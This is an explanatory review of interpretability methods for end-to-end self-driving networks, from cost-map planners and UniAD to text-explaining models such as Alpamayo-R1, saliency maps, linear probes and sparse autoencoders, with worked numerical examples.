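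In 2023, researchers at MIT used liquid networks to fly drones towards a target based on camera images. They reported that the networks worked in many conditions absent from the training data, and argued that this was because the networks had learned the causal structure of the task. The flights are evidence of robustness on a second kind of vehicle, but they support the causal explanation only indirectly, because a network could also succeed in new surroundings by using a non-causal cue that happened to remain reliable.

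A newer comparison suggests that making a network small is not enough to make its neurons readable. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) gave several kinds of recurrent network 19 neurons each, trained them to keep a simulated car in lane and measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the shape of the road. Activity in the LSTM, the CT-RNN and some other designs remained scattered. The paper proposes neurons whose resistance and capacitance both vary with the input. It again measures only correlation, so a neuron that follows the road closely may not be the one that controls the steering.

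### A cost for every place and time

Lane keeping requires one steering command at a time, but in city traffic a car also has to choose between manoeuvres. A planner can show the options it evaluated. Zeng, Luo and colleagues at Uber and the University of Toronto built such a planner in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021). Its inputs are a detailed map and the last ten sweeps of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

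Shared convolutional layers extract features from these inputs and pass them to two branches. One branch outputs a box around each detected vehicle and forecasts where the vehicle will be over the next three seconds. The other produces a cost volume, which assigns a number to every 20 cm square of ground around the car at each of seven moments, with higher numbers for worse places to be.

The planner then samples many paths that the car could physically follow. Half are straight lines, and the rest are circular arcs or curves of the kind a driver makes by turning the wheel at a steady rate. Each path has a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². The planner adds up the costs along each path and picks the cheapest:

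s* = arg min Σₜ cᵗ(sᵗ),

where sᵗ is the car's position at moment t and cᵗ is the cost map for that moment.

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s and a vehicle has stopped 34 m ahead. With only three moments and three sampled paths, the invented costs might be:

| Path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 2 | 6 | 300 | 308 |
| Change lane at the same speed | 4 | 30 | 10 | 44 |
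| Brake at 4 m/s² | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |

At constant speed, the car would be 36 m ahead after three seconds, where the stopped vehicle is, so that position has a cost of 300. Braking stops the car after 18 m and has the lowest total cost. An engineer can also see that the lane change was rejected mainly because of the cost of its position after two seconds, and can check what was there.

No one can label the correct cost of each square, so training relies on human driving. At each moment, the human's position should have a lower cost than the position on a sampled path, by a margin that grows with the distance between them. If the human's position has a cost of 5 and a position 4 m away has a cost of 7, the difference is 2 when it should be at least 4, so training pushes the two costs further apart. The margin is larger if the sampled path breaks a traffic rule or hits another vehicle. For each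 recorded drive, training uses only the sampled path that violates these margins most.

Zeng and colleagues checked the plans against recordings from 1,000 test scenarios. Within three seconds, 0.78% of the plans would have overlapped with another vehicle, compared with 1.72% for a network that copied human paths directly. That network's paths were closer to the human ones, so closeness to a human path was a poor measure of safety here.

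However, the boxes on the screen do not determine the costs, because separate branches produce the two. In the example, the detection branch could draw a correct box around the stopped vehicle while the cost branch assigned 5 instead of 300 to the same place. Keeping lane and speed would then cost 13, and the planner would choose it over braking. A passenger who saw the box would wrongly conclude that the car would avoid the vehicle. The cost map would be faithful, since the planner uses it to choose, but it would not show why the cost was low.

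One of the comparison planners did use the boxes. It assigned a penalty of 255 to every detected vehicle, 0 to the roads the car could take and 100 to everything else. Anyone could trace its choices from the display, but 2.21% of its plans would have led to a collision. Because the penalties were so crude, this result doesn't show that a traceable planner has to be worse. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes a learned planner that calculates the risk of each path from a map of predicted occupancy, which gives the probability that something will be in each place. Unlikely objects stay on the map, so an unlit lorry to which the network gives a probability of only 20% could still raise a path's risk. The engineer can change the occupancy and see whether the plan changes.

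### UniAD and the numbers behind the display

UniAD, short for Unified Autonomous Driving, extends the idea to more of the driving task. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents it as an alternative to networks that go straight from images to a path, which the paper considers inadequate in interpretability and safety guarantees. UniAD keeps the usual stages but trains them together to improve the final plan:

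1. An image network converts the camera views into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers describing the ground around the car.
2. A tracking module follows other road users, and a mapping module finds lanes, dividers and drivable areas.
3. A motion module forecasts several possible paths for each road user.
4. An occupancy module predicts which places will be occupied.
5. The planner uses information from the earlier stages to choose the car's future positions.

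Engineers can display the output of every stage and use it to locate faults, as in a modular stack.

The stages mostly exchange queries. Each query is a list of learned numbers that represents one road user or map element. The supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* explains that earlier forecasting modules typically worked from detected boxes and a detailed map, whereas UniAD's works from queries and the bird's-eye-view features. A box contains only position, size and direction, but a query might also encode that a pedestrian is looking at a phone or that a parked car's hazard lights are flashing.

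This extra information may improve the forecast, but it makes the display incomplete. Two pedestrians with identical boxes could have different queries and lead to different plans. The planner might also react to a faint trace of a cyclist in the bird's-eye-view features when no cyclist appears on the screen, and the car would seem to brake for no reason. Occupancy has a more direct role, because UniAD uses the predicted map to decide which features the occupancy module combines for each road user. Even so, a correct display at every stage doesn't prove that the plan depended on what it showed. To test that, engineers would have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the plan changes, as in methods for probing trained networks.

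OpenDriveLab, the group that released UniAD's code, gives an average collision rate of 0.31% for UniAD. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that this kind of validation was open-loop, meaning that it compared UniAD's plans with recorded traffic and the car never drove them. Errors therefore could not accumulate.

A planner can also get good open-loop scores without UniAD's stages. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a planner without them or the hand-drawn 3D labels needed to train them. Its collision rate at three seconds was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. UAD produced 7.2 plans per second, 3.4 times as many as UniAD. At 12 m/s, a car would travel about 5.7 m between plans with UniAD and about 1.7 m with UAD. The displayed stages may still help engineers find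 faults, but they add labelling work and computation.

### Faster planners with looser stages

Many of UniAD's successors were designed to run faster. VAD, also from 2023, represents lanes and paths as vectors instead of a dense grid, so it needs less computation. VADv2 selects from a large set of possible plans and learns from human driving how probable each one is. Engineers can rank the plans by probability, much as they can rank the Neural Motion Planner's paths by cost. However, the probabilities reflect what a human driver would be likely to choose, which is not always the safest plan.

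Other successors run the stages in parallel. *ALN-P3* (2025) describes PARA-Drive and DriveTransformer as parallel designs built for efficiency, and *AutoMoT* (2026) describes PARA-Drive as fully parallel, with its tasks sharing a bird's-eye view. This raises the same problem as the Neural Motion Planner. If the forecasts and the plan come from the same features but the forecasts never reach the planner, engineers could switch off the forecasts without changing the plan. The displayed forecasts would show what can be predicted from the shared features, which may not be what the planner uses.

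More recent planners often generate paths by diffusion, refining random noise step by step. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how DiffusionDrive shortens this process by starting from typical paths, called anchors. GoalFlow uses a related method, flow matching, and first introduces a goal point that constrains the generated paths. Unlike a forecast from a parallel branch, the goal point shapes the plan, so an engineer could move it and see how the path changes. This would not explain why the planner chose that goal.

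Guan and colleagues' 2026 review lists PlanT, which instead plans from representations of individual objects to make its decisions easier to explain. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) describes ReAL-AD, which divides driving into strategy, decision and operation, and credits this division with better interpretability. A car might display "overtake the parked van" as its strategy and "move left" as its decision. The operation level needs current information about the scene as well as the decision, so that the car can react if a cyclist appears in the left lane. That information can change the path without changing the displayed strategy.

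## Controllers that state their reasons in words

The planners in the previous section display boxes, maps and costs, which mean more to an engineer than to a passenger. Some driving models instead output a sentence with each action, such as "slow down because the light is red". Their builders argue that passengers and accident investigators can understand a sentence without knowing how the system works. The builders also hope that producing reasons will improve the driving, especially in situations that are rare in the training recordings.

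Whether the sentence explains the action depends on how the network connects the two. A model can generate the sentence after the decision, as a commentary on it, or beforehand, as an input to it.

### Commentary on a finished decision

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) added a commentary to a network that drives from camera images. To collect example explanations, they paid people online to watch 77 hours of dashcam video as if they were driving instructors. For each action, the annotators wrote down what the driver did and, separately, why. The dataset, BDD-X, covers more than 26,000 actions. The annotators had not driven the cars, so their reasons are guesses.

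The controller divides each image into 240 regions and gives each an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies each region's features by its weight, adds the results and computes the car's acceleration and change of course from the total. A region with a weight near zero therefore has almost no influence on the action.

Kim and colleagues trained this controller first and then froze it. A second network, the explanation generator, receives the chosen acceleration and change of course and produces a sentence word by word. The team compared three ways of linking its attention to the controller's:

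- With strong alignment, the generator uses the controller's own attention weights.
- With weak alignment, it computes its own weights, and training penalises the difference between the two sets.
- With no alignment, it can attend to anything in the image. Kim and colleagues call the result a rationalisation, because it justifies the action without drawing on how the controller reached it.

The penalty for weak alignment is Σ αᶜ(log αᶜ − log αʲ), where αᶜ is the controller's attention weight for a region and αʲ is the generator's. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on a traffic light and 0.2 on everything else, while the generator puts 0.4 on the light and 0.6 on everything else. The penalty is then about 0.33. It falls to zero when the two sets of weights are equal.

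In one test video, the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The aligned generators explained that this vehicle was moving slowly, while the unaligned one said that the car was turning right. Across 250 video clips, however, human judges rated 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations as correct, compared with 64.0% of the unaligned ones and 62.4% of the strongly aligned ones. The top two differ by five clips, which is weak evidence that alignment helps. An unfaithful explanation could also be rated correct, because the judges assessed whether it suited the scene.

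Even perfect alignment ensures only that both networks attend to the same place. The controller may respond to a car's hazard lights there while the other network generates a sentence about a stopped vehicle.

### Telling the explainer what the network decided

Later researchers often replaced free sentences with a fixed list of reasons. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe BDD-OIA, a dataset of complicated scenes whose annotations focus on the objects that influence a decision. Its labels cover four actions and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". Networks trained on it typically compute shared image features and pass them to two output parts (heads), one for the action and one for the reason.

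In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) object that the reason head in such networks does not receive the action head's output, so it might give a reason for stopping when the selected action is to move forward. Their model passes the probabilities of the four actions to the reason head along with the image features. They present this as new, although Kim and colleagues' generator already received the controller's outputs in 2018.

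They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. Their model scored 0.551 on reasons, slightly above the previous best of 0.538, and 0.710 on actions, below the previous best of 0.734. They also introduced a joint score that requires both a correct action and a correct reason. Their model scored 0.487 on this measure, and an earlier model scored 0.462.

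When the team gave the reason head the correct actions from the dataset, its score rose to 0.607. Hosseini Azad and colleagues conclude that the model explains a decision better when it is given the right one. But the action also makes a plausible reason easier to guess. Only 33 combinations of action and reason count as valid, so a reason head given the action "stop" can rule out "road is clear" without using the image. Since the correct answers are again human annotations, the higher score could reflect either better explanations or better rationalisations.

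In one scene, the model correctly predicted a right turn but gave the reason "no lane on the right", which is a reason not to turn right. It was also much worse at naming uncommon causes. Among reasons to stop, it scored 0.795 on traffic lights, which appear in 5,255 images, but only 0.114 on cyclists and other riders, which appear in 233.

In both models, information flows from the decision to the reason, so deleting the explanation part after training would not change the actions.

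### Generating the reason first

A vision-language-action model extends a vision-language model, a large network trained to produce text about images, to output a path as well. Many of these models generate a reason before the path, but this order doesn't guarantee that the reason affects the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing several designs. AutoVLA generates its actions as a continuation of the text, so the text is part of the input used to generate them. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers that represents the plan, not the text. In OmniDrive, the part that plans the path does not depend on the generated reasoning.

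NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from late 2025, passes its written reasons to the component that generates the vehicle's path. The accompanying paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), argues that these reasons should help control the vehicle as well as help people interpret its behaviour. According to the paper, this should improve safety because the model can reason through alternatives in words before acting, and other software can check whether the words match the path.

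The paper criticises earlier collections of driving explanations on three counts. Some are vague ("be cautious"), some cite irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some mention events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA's replacement, the Chain of Causation dataset, contains 700,000 video segments. The labelling procedure has four steps:

1. Find the moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver brakes, accelerates or steers.
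2. Using only the two seconds before that moment, list the things that could have influenced the decision, such as a pedestrian on a crossing.
3. Using the next six seconds, identify what the driver did. There are seven options for speed, including "yield", and eight for steering, including "lane change".
4. Write a short explanation that links the decision to the listed causes.

People verified roughly a tenth of the labels, and large AI models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. The procedure prevents the labels from citing future events, but the labellers still infer the driver's reason as outside observers, as BDD-X's labellers did. If a driver slowed down to read a street sign while a cyclist was crossing, the label would probably mention the cyclist.

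### From camera images to a path

The trained model first converts images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. It then generates the reason, typically about 40 tokens long. Finally, a smaller network, the trajectory decoder, produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. A formula converts these into positions on the road.

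The decoder uses flow matching, the method mentioned earlier for GoalFlow. In training, it receives mixtures of a recorded value a and random noise ε,

aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded value), and it learns to predict the direction a − ε. Suppose the noise is 1 and the human driver's acceleration was −4 m/s². The direction is −5, so five steps of 0.2 each lower the value by 1, from 1 to −4. On the road there is no recorded value, and the decoder has to predict the direction from the images, the motion history and the text.

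Generating the text slows the controller. On a powerful workstation processor, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds, compared with 29 milliseconds for a version that gives no reasons. At 12 m/s, the car travels 1.2 m during the longer computation and 0.35 m during the shorter one.

The decoder can produce a path without relying on the text, so the text is not a bottleneck like the concept layers described earlier. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the decoder has access to the model's internal values for the images and motion history as well as for the reason. The decoder could hardly work from the reason alone, because "yield to the cyclist" doesn't specify whether the cyclist is 18 m away or 40.

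### Rewarding agreement between words and path

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate the labelled reasons and the human drivers' paths. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, imitation alone left some reasons that contradicted the path or mentioned things absent from the scene. A further stage of reinforcement learning therefore had the model generate several answers for each scene and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score had three parts:

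- Another AI model compares the generated reason with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- A set of rules extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares it with the path. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
- The path loses points for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters:

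| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement of words and path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons made the text a worse guide to what the car would do. Adding the agreement reward fixed this, but that reward only compares the stated action with the path. If the text is "yield to the cyclist" and the car slows down, the reward is 1 regardless of why the car slowed down.

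The grades for the reasons are also open to question because an AI model assigns them. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

### How much the reasons improved the driving

The paper's main claim is a 12% improvement in planning accuracy on difficult recordings. The model proposed six paths for each scene, and the closest was on average 0.868 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 m for the same model trained without reasons. A third version output brief descriptions of its actions, such as "gentle decelerate", but no causes, and reached 0.928 m. About half the gain therefore did not require stated causes. The other half may come from the causes or from the extra computation of generating a longer text.

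On more ordinary recordings, the distance fell by only about 5%, from 0.834 m to 0.794 m. This fits the developers' argument that reasoning helps most in unusual situations.

NVIDIA also ran 75 difficult scenarios in a closed-loop simulator, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the car. The car left the road in 17% of runs without reasons and 11% with them. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, or less than one scenario, with margins of error of 3 and 2 percentage points. When NVIDIA left out encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was practically the same with reasons (0.87 km) as without (0.86 km). A test car also drove through city traffic without human intervention, which shows that the system can run on a real vehicle but doesn't establish a failure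 rate.

### Newer models and the first cars

The version NVIDIA released in December 2025 was trained only by imitation, according to Manalu and colleagues, so its training did not include the agreement reward. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5* lists reinforcement learning, route guidance and answers to users' questions among the additions. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, this model uses cameras all round the car and can output a high-level decision, such as "yield", alongside the reason and the path.

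The first announced production car with Alpamayo is a Mercedes-Benz. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said it would be on the road in the first quarter, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). But Trend Hunter's *Mercedes And Nvidia Launch Alpamayo Based AI Driving Suite* gives late 2026 for customer deliveries, and describes the system as driver assistance that leaves a person in charge.

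A car that uses Alpamayo technology may not generate reasons as it drives. NVIDIA recommends distilling the large model, which means training a smaller model that fits in the car to imitate its outputs. NVIDIA also suggests using the large model's paths and reasons to evaluate what the small model does. An accident investigator who relied on those reasons would be reading the large model's post hoc explanation of the small model's decision.

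### "Yielding to the cyclist"

Suppose a car approaches a speed bump while a cyclist crosses the road further ahead. The model outputs "yielding to the cyclist" and a path that slows down, but the trajectory decoder has responded to the bump. The cyclist is real and the car slows down, so the stated reason would probably get a high grade and the agreement reward would be 1. The monitor proposed in *Drive the Thoughts*, which compares the words with the path while the car is driving, would also detect no mismatch. If the next street has a cyclist but no bump, the model may output the same sentence with a path that doesn't slow down. Only then could the monitor detect a mismatch.

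Engineers can look for the real cause by replaying the original scene, changing one thing at a time and generating the path again:

- They replace the sentence with "the road is clear, keep speed" and leave the images alone. If the car still slows down, it was not relying on the sentence.
- They restore the model's normal operation and erase the cyclist from the images, including any shadow or reflection. If the car still slows down, the cyclist was not necessary for the decision.
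- They put the cyclist back and erase the speed bump. If the car now keeps its speed, the bump caused it to slow down.

Manalu and colleagues applied the sentence test to four driving models and the object-removal test to three of them. Any new wording may slightly change a decoder's output, so they also rephrased each sentence without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rephrasing.

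The tests can give different results. If the car still slows down when the sentence is rewritten, but not when the cyclist is erased, the original sentence named a real cause even though the decoder didn't use it. An investigator could still learn from the sentence, but it would not have improved that decision. The tests can also miss a cause. If either the bump or the cyclist alone would have slowed the car, erasing only one changes nothing, so the engineers have to erase both.

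Experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 have given conflicting results on how much its text affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence on the path, while Manalu and colleagues found a limited one. Another benchmark, cited in *Drive the Thoughts*, found that the reasoning does shape the car's actions.

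## Making a trained network's internal decisions visible

Engineers have to redesign a network or train it to produce extra outputs if they want concept layers or written reasons. Advocates of inspection would rather train whichever network drives best, then look inside it to find and correct its faults.

Hand-designed interfaces can lose crucial information, which is a common argument for end-to-end models and also an argument for leaving a network's design unchanged. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) gives this as a reason for the design of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, later named PilotNet. The same objection applies to concept bottlenecks.

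The other argument is that engineers who could locate a fault inside the network might correct it without retraining. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that teams who retrain a faulty model rely on little more than guesswork.

Inspection methods differ in what they can establish. For a network that brakes for hazard lights, one method might show that the output is sensitive to the image region around the lights. Another might show that the network's internal values encode the distance to the obstacle, even if that distance has no effect on the braking. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, engineers have to change it and see whether the braking changes.

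### Finding the pixels that matter

The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel xᵢ, the size of the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output f changes as the pixel gets brighter. It is fast to compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that these maps are hard to interpret because the pixel changes with the largest effect may not produce a realistic image.

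A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. If the hazard lights are so bright that the braking command is already at its maximum, dimming them slightly changes nothing. The map therefore leaves them out, even though the car would not brake without them.

Greydanus and colleagues instead blur one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes. Their networks play Atari video games and give each possible action a score. For a patch centred on position (i, j), the altered image is

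I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the original image, A is a blurred copy and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The saliency of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) is the list of action scores.

Suppose a driving network gives "brake" a score of 2 and "keep speed" a score of 0. Blurring the hazard lights changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, so the saliency is ½(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.6. Blurring a roadside tree changes them to 1.9 and 0.1, so the saliency is only 0.01. The method is slower than taking a gradient. Even when it blurs around only every fifth pixel in each direction, an 80 × 80 frame needs 256 extra runs of the network.

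Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could reveal when a network succeeds for the wrong reason. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control networks received random pixels there. Both groups scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly showed which networks relied on the hints.

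The maps also helped diagnose failures. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a car that the network should have avoided. In Ms. Pac-Man, several networks did not track the ghosts, so the team checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

A blur map shows which part of an image influences the network, but not which property of that part is responsible. If the hazard lights and the rear of the broken-down car fall within the same patch, engineers can't tell from the map whether the network responds to the brightness or the shape.

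### A map fast enough for a moving car

NVIDIA wanted a debugging tool that could run while the car was driving. The method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) describe in *VisualBackProp* reuses numbers that the steering network has already computed. Each convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The deep layers have coarse grids that retain mostly relevant information, while the early layers have fine grids with a lot of irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp combines them in four steps:

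1. Average the feature maps within each layer to get one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and repeat until the result is as large as the camera image.
4. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a lane marking and a pedestrian crossing both have a value of 0.8 in an early grid, but the deeper grid gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the two grids' values gives 0.72 for the lane marking and 0.08 for the crossing, so the crossing almost disappears from the map. Computing a map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output's value back through the network.

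*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained nothing like it.

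VisualBackProp uses only PilotNet's five convolutional layers and ignores the three fully connected layers that turn features into a steering command. For this reason, *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) questions whether the map shows what contributes to the output. Replacing the last three layers with ones that always steered straight ahead would not change the map.

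The mathematical justification has the same limit. For any pixel, Bojarski and colleagues multiply the activations (neuron outputs) along each route from that pixel to the last convolutional layer. They prove that the map's value is proportional to the pixel's value times the sum of these products. They argue that this approximates the pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, but the argument does not extend to the steering command.

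### Shifting the highlighted objects

NVIDIA therefore tested whether the highlighted objects controlled PilotNet's steering. Bojarski and colleagues selected all pixels above a threshold in the map and widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted either these regions, the background, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering across 200 images.

Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. These results, unlike the maps alone, are evidence that the highlighted regions cause the steering.

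The test is less informative about individual objects. Because of the 30-pixel margin, each object's surroundings moved with it, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image moved. The team also didn't compare the result with results for randomly chosen regions of the same size. A median can also hide individual images for which the map was wrong. A later section describes stricter tests of faithfulness that some saliency methods fail.

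### Reading forecasts with linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain a particular quantity. Engineers freeze the trained network, record its activations h at a chosen layer and train a simple classifier to predict the quantity from them. For each possible answer l, the classifier computes the score

wₗ · h + bₗ

from learned weights wₗ and a learned constant bₗ, and it selects the answer with the highest score. Since the probe can do so little computation of its own, accurate predictions suggest that the information is already present in an accessible form.

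Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to find out whether driving models anticipate the movements of other vehicles. They studied three models trained on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo:

- an imitation-learning model with 1.4 million parameters, trained on up to 80,000 scenes
- a reinforcement-learning model with 1.2 million parameters, trained on up to 10,000 scenes
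- SMART, an existing model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles at once

The first two receive a map and data about each vehicle, such as its speed and size, instead of camera images. The probes had to predict which square of a grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The grid had 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide.

The input data already contain some information about a vehicle's future position, so the team trained a second probe directly on them as a baseline. For positions one second ahead, the imitation model's probe exceeded the baseline's F1 score by 0.020 after training on 100 scenes, by 0.070 after 10,000 and by 0.061 after 80,000, so the gain stopped growing with more data at some point.

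The imitation model's F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 0.1, while its score for the car's own future position exceeded 0.5. The model may still encode forecasts of other vehicles in a form that a linear probe can't read. The F1 score also weights every square equally, so poor results on rarely occupied squares lower it.

Before collisions, the forecasts seemed to come late. The probe on the imitation model showed no clear concentration on the area around the car until the last second before impact. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 12 m in that second, but it needs 18 m to stop for a stationary obstacle under the braking rule from the first section. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but this result is based on far fewer collisions. Jeon and colleagues compared these moments with average driving, not with dangerous situations that the models handled safely,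 so late forecasts may be common in close encounters generally and not the reason for the crashes.

The team also removed all the other vehicles from the simulation, and the models left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. The models had apparently learned to use other vehicles for more than collision avoidance, perhaps because the recordings contain few empty roads.

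### Correcting a forecast inside the network

Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. An engineer might read the gap to an obstacle from the hazard-light network's activations only because the obstacle's size in the image reveals it.

To test whether the forecasts affect the plan, Jeon and colleagues changed them inside the network. A probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and moving along that direction raises the score for one square of the grid. The team took the activations g for one surrounding vehicle at an early layer and replaced them with

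g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σₛ wₗˢ.

Here S is the set of forecast times, |S| is the number of times in it, wₗˢ contains the probe's weights for square l at time s, and α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then ran as usual, and another probe read the car's own plan.

In some scenes, the team moved another vehicle's forecast into the car's path to see whether the plan would adapt. In others, it corrected a wrong forecast to see whether the plan would improve.

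| Model | Plan adapted to an altered forecast | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The imitation model changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for a new route, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed.

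These results are evidence that forecasts affect plans, which probing alone could not show. But the team read the new plans from inside the network and never tested them by driving a car, even in simulation, so the experiment doesn't establish that better forecasts would prevent collisions. The team also showed the effect of random forecasts in only a few examples and did not count how often a random change altered the plan.

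Research on robots that use vision-language-action models makes the same distinction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines reading a quantity from a model separately from steering its behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) checks whether a probe's direction affects the robot's behaviour by removing it from the activations. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the robot acts the same after the removal, the model was probably not relying on that direction.

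### Separating mixed features

Engineers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas dictionary learning searches the activations for recurring patterns without labels. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to read. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

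The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations x of the frozen one. Its encoder E converts x into a code z = E(x), and its dictionary D converts the code back into an approximation of x. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by a number λ that the engineers choose. This second term pushes most of the entries to zero. Each entry then represents a feature that ideally corresponds to one concept. Many versions, including the driving ones described below, drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of the code.

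Suppose a network has two neurons but represents three features: "hazard lights" as (1, 0), "pedestrian" as (0, 1) and "stopped lorry" as (0.6, 0.8). Two codes reconstruct the activations (0.6, 0.8) perfectly: 0.6 of "hazard lights" plus 0.8 of "pedestrian", or 1 of "stopped lorry". Training favours the second code because its entries add up to 1 rather than 1.4. If the scene contains hazard lights and a pedestrian instead, that code is wrong.

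### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPAD, which score candidate paths and select the best. They inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring stage. For GTRS, they chose a code with 256 entries, of which at most 64 could be active at once.

To work out what a feature represented, they looked at the scenes that activated it most and traced its influence back to the camera image. Several features responded to a vehicle ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Motzkus and Bernhard caution that not every feature has a clear meaning and that a complete dictionary of named features is generally not feasible. An assessor could therefore use the named features to find faults, but not to show that there are no others.

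They then measured causal effects by replacing each selected feature's value with its average and recording how the path scores changed. GTRS scores paths separately on criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. One "vehicle ahead" feature also affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. That association could mislead the planner if the car in front ran a red light. Inspection also exposed a fault in iPAD. Removing the rear camera's image left the features unchanged, so the planner appeared not to use that camera.

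For the repair, Motzkus and Bernhard chose a GTRS feature with a negative influence on several scores, along with two features closely correlated with it, and set all three to zero in every scene. They tested the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths against recorded traffic that does not react to the car. Higher values are better:

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
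|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying within the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

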